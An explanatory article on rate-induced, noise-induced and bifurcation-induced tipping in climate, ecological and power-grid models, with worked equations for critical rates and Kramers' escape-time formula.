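# Rate-induced and noise-induced tipping: abrupt change without a bifurcation

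## Three ways a system can tip

In the study of climate, ecosystems and other complex systems, tipping is a large and usually abrupt move from one state to a very different one, out of proportion to the disturbance that triggered it. Examples in *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2021) include shallow lakes that lose their underwater plants once nutrients pass a certain concentration, and power grids that black out once demand passes a certain level. The usual explanation is a bifurcation, in which outside conditions reach a critical level and the old state disappears or loses its stability. But a system can also leave a state that stays stable the whole time, either because conditions change faster than the system can follow (rate-induced tipping) or because random disturbances push the system out (noise-induced tipping).

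### A ball in a valley

The state of a system, such as the temperature of an ocean or the amount of plant life in a lake, can be pictured as the position of a ball in a hilly landscape. The slope under the ball determines which way the state changes and how fast. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, write this as dx/dt = −dV/dx, where x is the ball's position and V is the height of the ground. The ball has no momentum in this equation. It moves as if through thick syrup, faster on steeper ground, and stops where the ground is level.

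The shape of the landscape depends on a *forcing*, written λ(t), which is an outside condition that changes over time and acts on the system. For the climate, it might be the concentration of CO2 in the air, and for a power grid, the demand for electricity. If the forcing is held at one value, the landscape stops changing, and the result is called the *frozen system*. A valley floor in the frozen landscape is an *attractor*, a state to which the system returns after small disturbances. (An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a cycle that predator and prey populations repeat.) An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the ball settles on that valley floor, and the hilltop between two valleys is the threshold between their basins.

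When the forcing changes, the valley floor usually shifts. Its changing position is the *moving equilibrium*, where the ball would eventually settle if the forcing were held at its current value. The ball itself may be elsewhere. A ball that stays close to the moving equilibrium is *tracking* it, and the distance between the two is the *lag*.

A *bifurcation* is a value of the forcing at which an attractor appears, disappears or loses stability. The most important kind here is the fold, also called a saddle-node bifurcation. At a fold, the valley grows shallower until its floor meets the neighbouring hilltop, leaving only a slope. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, sort bifurcations into safe, explosive and dangerous. At a safe bifurcation, a new attractor grows smoothly out of the old one. At the rarer explosive kind, the system starts to range more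 widely but still comes back near its old state. A dangerous bifurcation, such as the fold, removes the attractor. The system jumps, and undoing the change in the forcing does not bring the old state back. In the other two cases, the system retraces its original path when the forcing is reversed.

The picture of a ball in a landscape is enough for the basic distinctions, but it doesn't fit every system. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) use a ball, a well and a hilltop to explain rate-induced tipping in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, but they add that some systems have no such landscape and that a stable state may itself be in motion. Most ecosystems lack a true landscape. Hastings and colleagues describe a substitute, the quasi-potential, which recovers valleys and passes from how a system behaves under weak noise.

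### Flattening, sliding and shaking

The classification now in general use comes from *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), published in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in 2012. An open system here is one whose future depends on outside inputs λ(t) as well as its present state x: dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)). The paper divides tipping in these systems into three categories.

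In *B-tipping*, the system's output changes abruptly or qualitatively because the attractor goes through a bifurcation. If the system's state is pictured as a ball resting in a valley, the valley flattens out and the ball rolls away. The speed of the forcing hardly matters, because the system tips if the forcing passes the critical level and stays there, however slowly it got there.

In *R-tipping*, the system fails to track an attractor that changes continuously. The valley can keep its full depth while it slides sideways. If it slides slowly, the ball follows a little behind the valley floor. But if it slides fast enough, the hilltop passes underneath the ball before the ball has moved far, and the ball rolls down the other side even though the valley never vanished. For tipping to occur in this simple picture, the slide must be long enough to carry the hilltop past the ball's old resting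 place, a condition called *threshold instability*. For a given change in the forcing, the *critical rate* is the speed at which the system stops tracking the attractor and tips.

Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish irreversible R-tipping, in which the system settles in another valley for good, from reversible R-tipping, in which it makes a large excursion and then returns. Certain nerve cells, known as type III, tip reversibly. They adjust to a slow rise in voltage, even to very high levels, and fire only if the voltage rises fast enough. Reversible R-tipping needs a system with at least two dimensions, because a ball confined to a line has no separate route back.

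In *N-tipping*, noisy fluctuations carry the system away from the neighbourhood of its attractor. Shaking the landscape eventually produces a run of jolts in the same direction that takes the ball over the hilltop. The valleys need not change, so a later run of jolts can also bring the ball back. The *escape time* is the average wait before noise drives the system out of a basin, and it shortens as the valley becomes shallower.

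Ashwin and colleagues stress that neither R-tipping nor N-tipping requires any change in stability. Finding a stable attractor with the forcing held fixed at each of its values therefore rules out only B-tipping.

Each mechanism can cause tipping alone, but Ashwin and colleagues expect realistic models to combine them. Speeding up a forcing may cause R-tipping before the forcing reaches the bifurcation, or it may prevent B-tipping that a slower change would have caused. They sketch a system that shows both effects. It tips when the forcing rises slowly, does not tip at intermediate speeds, and tips when the forcing rises fast. Noise can tip a system before it reaches a fold, because the valley has already become shallow enough for ordinary disturbances to push the system out. Thompson and Sieber calculate the probability of this early escape. Hastings and colleagues point out that noise can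 also lower the critical rate for R-tipping.

The same review casts doubt on a strict border between R- and N-tipping. Some noise has a long memory, meaning it drifts in one direction for a while before it turns, so over short periods it looks just like a changing condition even though it is random. Hastings and colleagues also list types of tipping added since 2012. Among them are shock tipping, in which one large disturbance is enough, and phase tipping, in which a disturbance of a given size causes tipping only if it comes at the right point of a cycle. In long-transient tipping, a system that had seemed settled was only moving very slowly. Several of these types are closely related to N-tipping. The three letters remain useful for naming mechanisms but are less useful for classifying events, because a real collapse will often need more than one mechanism.

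### The timescale condition

Analysing a changing system through its frozen landscapes is legitimate only if the landscape changes slowly. Hastings and colleagues call this an implicit assumption of the B-tipping account, which in its pure form treats the forcing as infinitely slow. Thompson and Sieber had stated a practical version in 2010, as a requirement for methods that estimate from a record of past behaviour how near a system is to a bifurcation:

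κ_drift ≪ κ_crit ≪ κ_stab

Each κ is a rate, and ≪ means "much smaller than". The first, κ_drift, is the average rate of change of the forcing, such as the supply of fresh water to the North Atlantic. The second, κ_crit, is the rate at which the system recovers from a small disturbance in its slowest direction, where it is about to lose stability. The third, κ_stab, is the rate of recovery in every other direction. The right-hand inequality lets an analyst treat a complicated system as a ball moving along a single line. The left-hand inequality is the timescale condition itself, which requires the forcing to drift much more slowly than the system recovers.

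Ashwin and colleagues remark that there is no *a priori* reason for a system's forcing to change more slowly than the system recovers. The two rates have separate causes. In the North Atlantic, for example, melting ice and changes in rainfall determine how fast fresh water enters, while the ocean's own circulation determines how fast it recovers from a disturbance. The condition may often have held by chance when natural forcings were slow. Ritchie and colleagues argue that human activity has made this much less likely, because climate, ecosystems, infrastructure and economies now face conditions that change quickly enough to keep them far from their moving equilibria.

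Even a slow forcing breaks the condition close to a fold. As the valley flattens, the recovery rate κ_crit falls to zero, but the drift rate κ_drift does not. Thompson and Sieber note that the drift must therefore become faster than the recovery when the forcing is very near its critical value, so the condition can hold for most of a record and fail at the end, where the jump takes place. This failure can delay the jump, but the idea of B-tipping still largely holds, because the ball is about to lose its valley anyway.

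A deeper difficulty is that κ_drift measures the wrong thing. The ball has to follow the valley floor, whose speed is the rate at which the forcing changes multiplied by the distance the floor moves per unit of forcing. Suppose a system recovers from disturbances in about ten years, and the forcing takes a hundred years to run its course. The forcing looks ten times slower than the recovery. But if the valley floor travels twenty times the distance between the floor and the hilltop over that century, it covers that distance every five years. A ball that needs ten years to close most of a gap will fall behind until the hilltop has passed it. Wieczorek and colleagues point out more generally that R-tipping can occur under forcings much slower than the system's recovery, provided the position of the equilibrium is sensitive enough to the forcing. The units also differ. A rise in CO2 in parts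 per million per year cannot be compared with a recovery rate per year until someone works out how far the equilibrium moves, which is one reason Ashwin and colleagues found κ_drift hard to define in general.

A system is guaranteed to track its moving equilibrium if the equilibrium stays stable and the forcing changes slowly enough. How slow that is depends on the system, so researchers have to work it out case by case.

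### From random weather to fast warming

The ideas behind N-tipping entered climate science first. In *Stochastic climate models*, Hasselmann (1976) divided the climate system into a fast part, the weather, which varies over days, and a slow part (oceans, ice, vegetation), which responds over months, years or longer. Earlier models of the slow part had averaged out the weather, but Hasselmann included it as a random forcing. The effects of many small kicks then accumulate in the slow part, much as a heavy particle drifts when lighter ones hit it, and the climate wanders even though no outside condition has changed.

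Ashwin and colleagues trace noise-induced tipping back to Hasselmann's paper. This is fairer for the noise than for the tipping, because Hasselmann proposed the model as an alternative to theories in which feedbacks flip the climate between states. He objected that such "flip-flop" transitions do not match the continuous range of variation in climate records. Jumps between states came from later work, such as Sutera's, which added noise to a simple model with a warm and a cold climate.

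Research on rate dependence has a more scattered history. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Stocker and Schmittner in which a model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, collapses if CO2 rises fast enough. Discussion of climate tipping still centred on bifurcations for years afterwards. In 2008 Lenton and colleagues listed nine parts of the climate system that human activity might tip. Thompson and Sieber, summarising that list, note that a bifurcation is at least possible for eight of the nine, and do not list the speed of change as a cause. In 2010 Ditlevsen and Johnsen objected that noise alone could cause tipping, in which case methods for forecasting a bifurcation would not be reliable.

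Luke and Cox's model of peat soil fitted neither account. In the model, microbes give off heat as they break down peat, and the soil overheats if the air warms too quickly. *Excitability in ramped systems* (Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues, 2010; in print 2011) explained why. The model has exactly one stable state at every fixed air temperature, so there is no bifurcation to cross and no second stable state to move to. It also contains no noise. The soil still overheats when the air warms faster than a critical rate. Wieczorek, Ashwin and Cox, who had all worked on that paper, then wrote the 2012 classification with Renato Vitolo, which named the mechanism rate-induced tipping and listed it alongside bifurcation-induced and noise-induced tipping.

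### Safe levels and safe speeds

Limits on dangerous change are usually levels, such as a temperature or a concentration of CO2. Keeping the forcing below the critical level prevents B-tipping but not R-tipping. Even when the forcing stays well short of any bifurcation, a fast change can tip a system that would have kept up with a slower change between the same two values.

Ritchie and colleagues give an example from the British power grid. The operators expected demand to surge after England's semi-final in the 1990 football World Cup (which the paper calls Euro 1990) and prepared enough capacity for it, but they did not foresee extra time and penalties. When the match finally ended, demand rose so steeply that the controllers had too little time to respond, and the country came close to a blackout. In their reading, the height of the peak was manageable, and the problem was the speed of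 the rise, which the plan had not covered. They say only that this was "arguably" R-tipping, and the caution is right because nobody measured a critical rate that evening.

Reversing the forcing too quickly can also tip a system. A fast reversal is the natural response to an approaching bifurcation, but it moves the valley too. Ritchie and colleagues show in a simple model that a fast reversal can tip a system that a slower one would have kept in its original state.

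N-tipping shows that a stable state may not last, since stability only means that the ball returns after a *small* disturbance. Hastings and colleagues explain that under ordinary persistent noise, a system with several stable states spends only a finite time in each, even if outside conditions never change. That time may be a decade or longer than the age of the Earth, and the state is called stable in either case. The ball can also leave without the valley first becoming shallower. Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect that warning methods designed for B-tipping, which look for a gradual loss of stability, would give useful predictions for N-tipping or R-tipping. Wieczorek and colleagues have since acknowledged that some of the same signals may also occur before R-tipping.

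## Theory: how a change can be too fast to follow

The faster a valley slides, the further the ball lags behind the valley's lowest point. Whether the ball tips depends on how large this lag becomes at a given speed and how large a lag the system can withstand. The simplest model of rate-induced tipping treats these as separate quantities and compares them.

### Lag and tipping radius

Ashwin and colleagues assume that a system moves back towards its moving equilibrium at a speed proportional to its distance from it:

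dx/dt = M(x − x̃)

Here x is the state, x̃ is the moving equilibrium, and M is the recovery matrix, which sets how fast a displacement in each direction shrinks. In one dimension M is a single negative number, −k, where k is the recovery rate. The equation applies only while the lag is smaller than a fixed distance R, the *tipping radius*. A system whose lag reaches R has tipped.

Suppose that x̃ moves along a line at a constant speed r. The lag g grows by r per unit of time because the equilibrium is moving away, and it shrinks by kg because the system is recovering:

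dg/dt = r − kg

The two effects balance when g = r/k, and the lag settles at that value. If a lake recovers at a rate of 0.1 per year and its equilibrium moves by 2 units a year, the lake ends up 20 units behind. It tips if R is less than 20. In several dimensions, r becomes a velocity vector and the inverse matrix M⁻¹ replaces 1/k, so the lag is |M⁻¹r|, the length of the vector M⁻¹r. The system tips when the lag reaches R.

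The direction of the drift now matters as well as its speed, because a system may recover quickly in one direction and slowly in another. The system is safe at speeds that keep the lag below R in every direction, and it tips at speeds that push the lag above R in every direction. At speeds in between, whether it tips depends on the direction of the drift.

Most forcings speed up and slow down, and then the lag depends on the past as well. It becomes a weighted sum of the equilibrium's earlier speeds, in which older ones count for less. The paper's original treatment of this case needed a published correction, which the mathematician Clare Hobbs helped to prepare. Suppose that a disturbance always shrinks to at most c·e^(−βu) times its original size after a time u. The corrected condition guarantees tracking if

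(c/β)·r_max < R

where r_max is the highest speed the equilibrium has reached so far. In one dimension c is 1 and β is k, so the condition is the old one with the top speed in place of the steady speed.

In more dimensions, the steady formula can greatly underestimate the lag. In one of the paper's examples, the system spirals back to equilibrium, turning through 5 radians in the time a displacement takes to shrink by a factor of e. A steady drift at speed 1 produces a lag of only about 0.2, because the spiral rotates the accumulated lag and most of it cancels. But if a drift at the same speed changes direction in step with the spiral, nothing cancels and the lag grows to 1. The corrected condition allows for this worst case. No similar condition guarantees tipping whenever the top speed exceeds some threshold, because a very fast movement may end before the equilibrium has gone far.

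### A hillside and its steepest slope

The linear model takes the tipping radius as given. Ashwin and colleagues' next example contains an actual hilltop:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with dλ/dt = r

With λ fixed and μ positive, the system has a stable equilibrium at x = −λ − √μ (the valley floor) and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ (the hilltop). When λ rises, both move towards lower x at the same speed, so they stay 2√μ apart and the landscape keeps its shape.

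It helps to measure the ball's position relative to the sliding landscape, as y = x + λ. The valley floor is then always at y = −√μ and the hilltop at y = +√μ. The rate of change of y is that of x plus that of λ, so

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

If r is smaller than μ, this equation has two resting points, at y = −√(μ − r) and y = +√(μ − r). A ball at the lower one follows the valley at a constant lag. As r increases, the two points approach each other, and at r = μ they merge at y = 0, halfway between the valley floor and the hilltop. If r is larger than μ, there is no resting point, and y increases without limit. The critical rate for an endless drift is therefore μ.

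The linear model estimates the critical rate as 4μ, the product of the recovery rate near the valley floor, 2√μ, and the distance from the floor to the hilltop, also 2√μ. This is four times too high, because the model assumes that the pull towards the floor strengthens all the way to the hilltop. The real pull, μ − y², reaches its maximum of μ halfway up and drops to zero at the top. In the landscape picture, μ is the steepest slope on the hillside, which sets the ball's maximum speed, and the ball cannot keep up with a valley that moves faster than that.

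The linear formula gives the right critical rate only with an "effective" tipping radius of √μ/2, a quarter of the real distance. This correction differs from system to system. In the spiralling example, the linear estimate is 5.10 and the true critical rate is 3.55. The critical rate also depends on where the ball starts. If it starts at some y₀ between 0 and √μ, the critical rate is only μ − y₀², so noise that pushes the ball just before a ramp can cause it to tip at a rate that would otherwise be safe.

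The equation for y has a fold at r = μ, where its two equilibria merge and vanish, but the frozen system has no fold because it keeps its valley and hilltop at every value of λ. The fold in y removes the steady lag, the state in which the ball stays a fixed distance behind the valley floor. Ashwin and colleagues say that "the ability to track" bifurcates, not the equilibrium itself. They add that r stays constant throughout each run, whereas in B-tipping the quantity that crosses the bifurcation changes over time.

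### A ramp that stops

Real forcing does not drift forever. Suppose instead that μ = 1, that the ball starts at rest on the valley floor, and that λ rises at speed r until it has increased by D. The valley then stops, and the ball rolls back if it is still below the hilltop at y = +1.

An instantaneous shift would leave x unchanged and raise y from −1 to D − 1. The new y is above the hilltop only if D is greater than 2, which is the condition for threshold instability in this system. With a smaller D, the system does not tip, however fast the shift.

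Take D = 3. The ramp lasts for a time D/r. While it lasts, y obeys dy/dt = y² + (r − 1), and for r above 1 the time the ball needs to go from y = −1 to y = +1 is

2·arctan(1/√(r − 1)) / √(r − 1)

The ball tips if it reaches the hilltop before the ramp ends.

| Speed r | Duration of the ramp | Time needed to reach the hilltop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.70 | tracks |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.57 | tracks |
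| 2.16 | 1.39 | 1.39 | borderline |
| 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.12 | tips |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | tips |

The critical rate is about 2.16, more than double the value for an endless drift. At r = 2 the valley moves too fast for the ball to follow indefinitely, and the ball has climbed to y = 0.87 when the ramp stops, but it still rolls back. The critical rate depends on the size of the change as well as on the system. It falls from about 14 for D = 2.1 to about 1.3 for D = 5 and about 1.08 for D = 10, so a rate that is safe for one change can cause tipping in a larger one.

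The direction of the change also matters. If λ falls by 3 instead of rising, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − 1 − r, which has a stable resting point at y = −√(1 + r) for every r. The ball now lags on the side away from the hilltop, so the system does not tip, however fast λ falls.

### Threshold instability in general

The same pattern appears in a model of plants and grazing animals in O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019). In the model, herbivores graze less and gain less from what they eat once the plants become too dense. Rabbits, for example, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators. Under the relevant conditions, the frozen system has two stable states, one in which herbivores keep the plants short and one with only plants.

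If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the herbivores multiply and keep the plants at the same density as before. If it rises too fast, the plants grow past the density at which the herbivores do best. The herbivores then start to decline, the plants become denser still, and the herbivores die out. In one of the paper's examples, the growth rate rises from 0.75 to 1.35 per day without crossing a bifurcation. The herbivores survive the rise at one speed and go extinct when it happens twice as fast. For large rises, the outcome depends almost entirely on the steepest part of the rise, and the herbivores die out if the growth rate there increases by more than about 0.045 per day each day. Similarly, the critical rate of the worked ramp approaches μ as D grows.

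The condition behind this, which O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call *basin instability*, is that the old equilibrium lies outside the basin of attraction for the new forcing. In the example, this happens once the growth rate passes about 1.08. Wieczorek and colleagues generalise the condition to threshold instability, which also covers thresholds that do not separate two attractors. Both conditions concern only the frozen system, so a researcher can calculate the equilibrium at one value of the forcing and the threshold at another, and compare the two without simulating any change over time.

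Wieczorek and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium is threshold unstable along a range of forcing values, then some forcing that runs through that range causes R-tipping. A slow enough change lets the system track the moving equilibrium, while a sudden jump leaves it on the wrong side of the threshold, so the outcome must switch at some speed in between.

The theorem guarantees that *some* timing of the change will tip the system, but a particular timing may not. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek illustrate this with a simple system in which they can adjust how strongly the equilibrium shifts with the forcing. With a moderate shift, the equilibrium is basin unstable, but smoothly raising and then lowering the forcing causes no R-tipping at any speed. The same rise and fall can cause R-tipping when the shift is four times as strong.

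A system without threshold instability can still tip if it has more than one dimension. In one dimension it is safe, because it can only move towards its equilibrium, like a ball rolling to a valley floor. In two or more dimensions, it may first move away from its equilibrium and cross a threshold on the way. Kiers and Jones, whose work both papers cite, found this kind of R-tipping in two dimensions. Ritchie and colleagues report that threshold instability appears to be necessary and sufficient for R-tipping in their models of an ecosystem, the Atlantic circulation and a power grid. Checking for threshold instability is therefore a good first test, but a system without it still needs a simulation.

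### The critical rate as a path to an edge state

When the ramp in the worked example runs at exactly the critical rate, the ball reaches the hilltop just as the valley stops, and the ball stays balanced there. Wieczorek and colleagues build their general theory on this borderline case.

In more than one dimension, the boundary between two outcomes resembles a ridge in a mountain range. A ball placed exactly on the ridge rolls along it to the lowest point nearby, a mountain pass. The pass corresponds to an *edge state*, which attracts states on the boundary and repels those on either side. An edge state can also be an unstable cycle rather than a point, as in a model of the Atlantic circulation that Ritchie and colleagues examine.

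At the critical rate, the system leaves its old attractor and ends up at an edge state of the changed system. If the change is slightly slower or faster, the system follows almost the same path, stays near the edge state for a while, and then leaves on one side or the other. Tipping is irreversible if the two sides lead to different attractors, and reversible if they lead to the same one. In the herbivore model, a change at the critical rate makes the ecosystem follow a moving *unstable* equilibrium, which O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call "somewhat surprising".

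To compare different forcings, the theory fixes the shape and size of a change and varies only its speed. The forcing takes the form λ(rt), so doubling r makes it pass through the same sequence of values in half the time. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, r is then a rate per second or per year whatever the units of the forcing, and it stays constant even if the forcing speeds up and slows down.

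Finding the critical rate then becomes a geometrical problem. Wieczorek and colleagues consider forcings that start near one constant value and settle exponentially towards another. They replace time by a variable s that runs from −1 in the infinite past to +1 in the infinite future, so the system's whole history fits into a finite interval. The old attractor lies at s = −1 and the new edge state at s = +1. A rate r is critical if the path that leaves the old attractor arrives exactly at the edge state, and if the path switches from one side of the threshold to the other as r passes through that value. Mathematicians call such a path a connecting orbit.

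For thresholds of this regular kind, the condition is necessary and sufficient, so it also covers the cases that threshold instability does not. To apply it, a researcher can start with one rate at which the system tracks and one at which it tips, then keep halving the interval between them to find the critical rate. Existing software can then follow the connecting orbit as other features of the system change, and draw a map of critical rates much like an ordinary bifurcation diagram.

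### Tipping with only one attractor

A system can tip even if the frozen system has a single attractor that draws in every starting point. Ashwin and colleagues construct an example with a fast variable x₁ and a slow variable x₂:

ε·dx₁/dt = x₂ + λ − x₁(1 − x₁)

dx₂/dt = −(x₁ + x₁² + x₁³ + x₁⁴ + x₁⁵)

The small number ε makes x₁ react much faster than x₂. For every fixed λ, the only equilibrium is x₁ = 0, x₂ = −λ.

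Let u = x₂ + λ. The fast variable quickly settles where x₁(1 − x₁) = u, which is possible only while u is at most 1/4, the maximum of x₁(1 − x₁), reached at x₁ = 1/2. When λ rises at speed r, u changes at a rate of r minus the sum in the second equation. If the sum reaches r while x₁ is below 1/2, the system follows at a steady lag. At x₁ = 1/2 the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 31/32, so this is the critical rate when ε is very small. If λ rises faster, u passes 1/4, and x₁ has no nearby equilibrium and rises rapidly. The growing sum then drives x₂ down. Tipping here is a long excursion, because the system must return to its only attractor once the forcing stops.

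The critical rate in this example is comparable to the speed of the slow variable, x₂. An analyst who measured only how quickly x₁ recovers would conclude that the forcing was far too slow to matter. Tracking is certain only if the forcing is slow compared with both x₁ and x₂.

The line the system crosses at x₁ = 1/2 is a *quasithreshold*. Unlike a ridge, it has no edge state where a trajectory could stay balanced forever. Excursions grow steeply but continuously as the change gets faster, so the critical rate depends on how large an excursion counts as tipping. Overheating peat soils are an example of this kind of tipping. Wieczorek and colleagues exclude quasithresholds from their theorems and say that no rigorous definition suited to applications exists yet.

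A system with only one attractor can still have a true threshold rather than a quasithreshold. States on both sides of the threshold end up at the same attractor, but those on one side reach it directly and those on the other take a much longer route. Wieczorek and colleagues call this an excitability threshold, and their theorems cover it.

### Changes that reverse

A forcing often rises and then falls again. Suppose that in the worked ramp λ rises by D at speed r and immediately returns at the same speed. During the return the valley slides back towards the ball, which helps the ball recover. For D = 3 the reversal prevents tipping at every speed, including those above 2.16. For D = 5 the system tips at speeds between about 1.37 and 33, so there are two critical rates. Below the lower rate the ball keeps up with the valley well enough to avoid tipping, and above the upper rate the pulse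 ends before the ball has moved far.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek find the same thing in the herbivore model. When the size of a pulse is plotted against its speed, tipping occurs in a tongue-shaped region at intermediate speeds. The ecosystem is most vulnerable when the timescale of the change is close to the ecosystem's own. They call combinations of size and speed *points of return* if a one-way change would tip the system but reversing it prevents tipping, and *points of no return* if the reversal comes too late.

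The worked ramp also shows how a fast reversal can tip a system, which O'Keeffe and Wieczorek call *return tipping*. Lowering λ by 3 is safe at any speed. But if λ returns to its old value faster than 2.16 after the ball has settled, the system tips, even though every value of λ along the way is harmless in itself.

When a pulse also crosses a fold for a short time, B-tipping and R-tipping interact. Ritchie and colleagues study a model in which the equilibrium shifts as the forcing approaches the fold, and they find up to three critical rates for a pulse of fixed size:

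- A very slow pulse spends so long beyond the fold that the system tips.
- A somewhat faster pulse returns in time, and the system recovers.
- A faster one still avoids B-tipping but causes R-tipping.
- The fastest pulses end before the system reacts.

The advice to reverse a dangerous forcing "as fast as possible" is reliable only if a very fast reversal is possible, because speeding up a slow reversal to a moderately fast one can make things worse.

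In their power-grid model, Ritchie and colleagues compare three surges in demand, all of which stay below the critical level. The slowest ends in a permanent blackout because demand drops too late. During the middle one, the voltage falls for a while and then recovers, which is reversible tipping. The fastest causes no noticeable disruption.

At a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, an equilibrium loses stability when an unstable cycle shrinks onto it. A system that drifts slowly through such a point can stay near the equilibrium for some time after it becomes unstable, and this delay does not vanish however slow the drift is. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek find that pulses that cross this bifurcation can have three critical rates, and several more for certain sizes of pulse, even where the equilibrium is not basin unstable and pure R-tipping does not occur. Finding several critical rates therefore does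 not prove that R-tipping caused the change.

### Cycles, chaos and fractal sets of critical rates

If the system's attractor is a cycle rather than a state of rest, the outcome can depend on the phase, meaning where the system is in the cycle when the change begins. Wieczorek and colleagues note that instead of a single critical rate, there may then be an interval of rates at which some starting phases lead to tipping and others do not. Earlier work by Alkhayuon and Ashwin calls this partial tipping. In a predator-prey cycle, for example, a rate that is safe if the change begins one year may be unsafe if it begins the next. If the attractor is chaotic, a researcher can at best work out the probability of tipping, by weighting each starting state by how often the system visits it.

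In some systems the edge state is itself chaotic, and the threshold between outcomes is a fractal that folds back on itself at ever finer scales. As the speed of the forcing increases, the end state may cross this threshold repeatedly. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that there can then be infinitely many critical rates within a small range. A tiny error in the speed would switch the prediction between safety and collapse. Ritchie and colleagues mention an ocean model by Lohmann and Ditlevsen that appears to have such a threshold.

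A system is still guaranteed to track a stable equilibrium if conditions change slowly enough, however tangled the basin boundary is. At higher speeds, if the boundary is fractal, whether the system tips at one speed is a poor guide to whether it tips at nearby speeds.

Even one-dimensional systems can have several critical rates without a reversal, if something else changes at the same time. Longo and colleagues studied a valley that slides smoothly from one position to another while a second, bounded input also varies. They found that ranges of speed at which the system tips can alternate with ranges at which it doesn't.

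### The dispute over the definition

The earliest definition counted a system as tipped once it left a fixed radius around its moving equilibrium. A later one, for forcings that settle at a final value, asks whether the system ends up at the final position of that equilibrium. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, object that neither works for forcings that never settle. One of their counterexamples is

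dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt))

The equilibrium grows exponentially, and the system follows it along x = e^(rt)/(1 + r). The gap between the two grows without limit, so under both definitions the system would tip at every positive r. But no change is abrupt at any speed, because all starting points converge on the same trajectory, which changes smoothly with r.

Their second counterexample is a version of the worked example in which the drift never ends. Below the critical rate, the system trails the equilibrium at a constant distance. A definition based on reaching the equilibrium therefore classifies the system as tipped even when the drift is very slow. That definition misses the real change, which happens when the system can no longer keep a constant distance from the equilibrium.

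Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose a definition based on the *pullback attractor* rather than the moving equilibrium. The pullback attractor is the trajectory that solutions approach at a given time as their starting times move further into the past. Below the critical rate, it also attracts nearby solutions forward in time. Under their definition, R-tipping is the loss of this forward attraction as r changes. This loss never occurs in the first counterexample and occurs exactly at the critical rate in the second.

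Kuehn and Longo have proved that, for one-dimensional systems whose forcing settles at a constant value, the new definition agrees with the one based on the final equilibrium under standard assumptions. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau say nobody yet knows whether the two agree in higher dimensions. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid the counterexamples by considering only forcings that settle. They see many parallels with the proposal but expect general results for other forcings to need strict assumptions. They also warn that crossing a quasithreshold may involve no change in the pullback attractor.

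That last objection matters most for applications. A soil that overheats and cools again ends in its original state at every speed of warming. Under a definition based only on the final state, this would count as successful tracking, although the excursion does the damage. For such systems the old idea of a tipping radius remains useful, provided the researcher states how large a departure counts as tipping. The disagreement over endless drift is largely a matter of definition, since any real ramp stops and both sides would find the same critical rate for the worked example.

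## Theory: how random disturbances drive a system out of a stable state

Without noise, the critical rate is a sharp line between tracking and tipping. Real systems also undergo many small disturbances that nobody can model one by one. The usual way to include them is to add a random term to the equation for the ball in its valley:

dx = −V′(x)dt + σdW

Here dx is the change in the ball's position during a short time dt. The first term, with V′(x) for the slope, is the downhill motion from the noise-free equation. The second term is a random kick, where σ is the strength of the noise. Each dW is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance dt, and does not depend on earlier kicks. The running total of these kicks, W, is called Brownian motion. On flat ground, it would carry the ball only about ten times as far in a hundred time units as in one, because most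 kicks cancel.

In a valley, the slope limits this wandering. If the ball recovers at rate k near the valley floor, its position there settles into a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√(2k). The ball spends exponentially less time on higher ground. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011), a review of the mathematics of escape, gives the long-run share of time that the ball spends near a position x as proportional to exp(−2V(x)/σ²).

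### Kramers' formula

Suppose that the valley floor is at a and the hilltop at b, and that the barrier between them has height ΔV = V(b) − V(a). The average time the ball takes to cross into the next valley is then

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(a)·|V″(b)|) × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

where V″ is the curvature of the ground. This is Kramers' formula. The exponential part is older and comes from chemistry, where van 't Hoff proposed it for the speed of reactions and Arrhenius justified it physically. Eyring and Kramers added the factor in front.

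The exponential factor comes from the number of failed attempts before the ball escapes. In each fixed stretch of time, the ball has a small probability p of receiving a run of kicks that carries it over the hilltop. If it fails, it falls back to the valley floor, and its next attempt doesn't depend on the last, so it needs 1/p attempts on average. For weak noise, p shrinks roughly as exp(−2ΔV/σ²).

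The factor in front of the exponential depends on the curvature of V at the valley floor and the hilltop. In one dimension, the exact average crossing time is 2/σ² times a double integral of exp(2[V(z) − V(y)]/σ²), where y runs over positions in the valley and z over positions on the way out. Under weak noise, only values of y near the floor and values of z near the hilltop contribute much. Each integral then reduces to the area under a bell curve, σ√(π/curvature), and the σ² in their product cancels the one in 2/σ². Low curvature at either place lengthens the wait, because a broad valley floor gives the ball more room to wander without climbing, and on a flat hilltop it lingers and often drifts back.

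The formula requires noise that is weak relative to the barrier, with σ²/2 much smaller than ΔV. In one dimension, its relative error shrinks in proportion to σ. It also assumes that the landscape stays fixed until the system escapes and that the kicks are Gaussian and independent.

### A double well

Take the landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valley floors at x = −1 and x = +1 and a hilltop at x = 0. The ground is at height −1/4 on the floors and 0 at the top, so the barrier is 1/4. The curvature is 2 at the floors and −1 at the top. Kramers' formula becomes

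T ≈ (2π/√2) × exp(0.5/σ²) ≈ 4.44 × exp(0.5/σ²)

| Noise strength σ | Typical distance from the valley floor | Average escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 1,150 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 13,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.2 million |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 20 billion |

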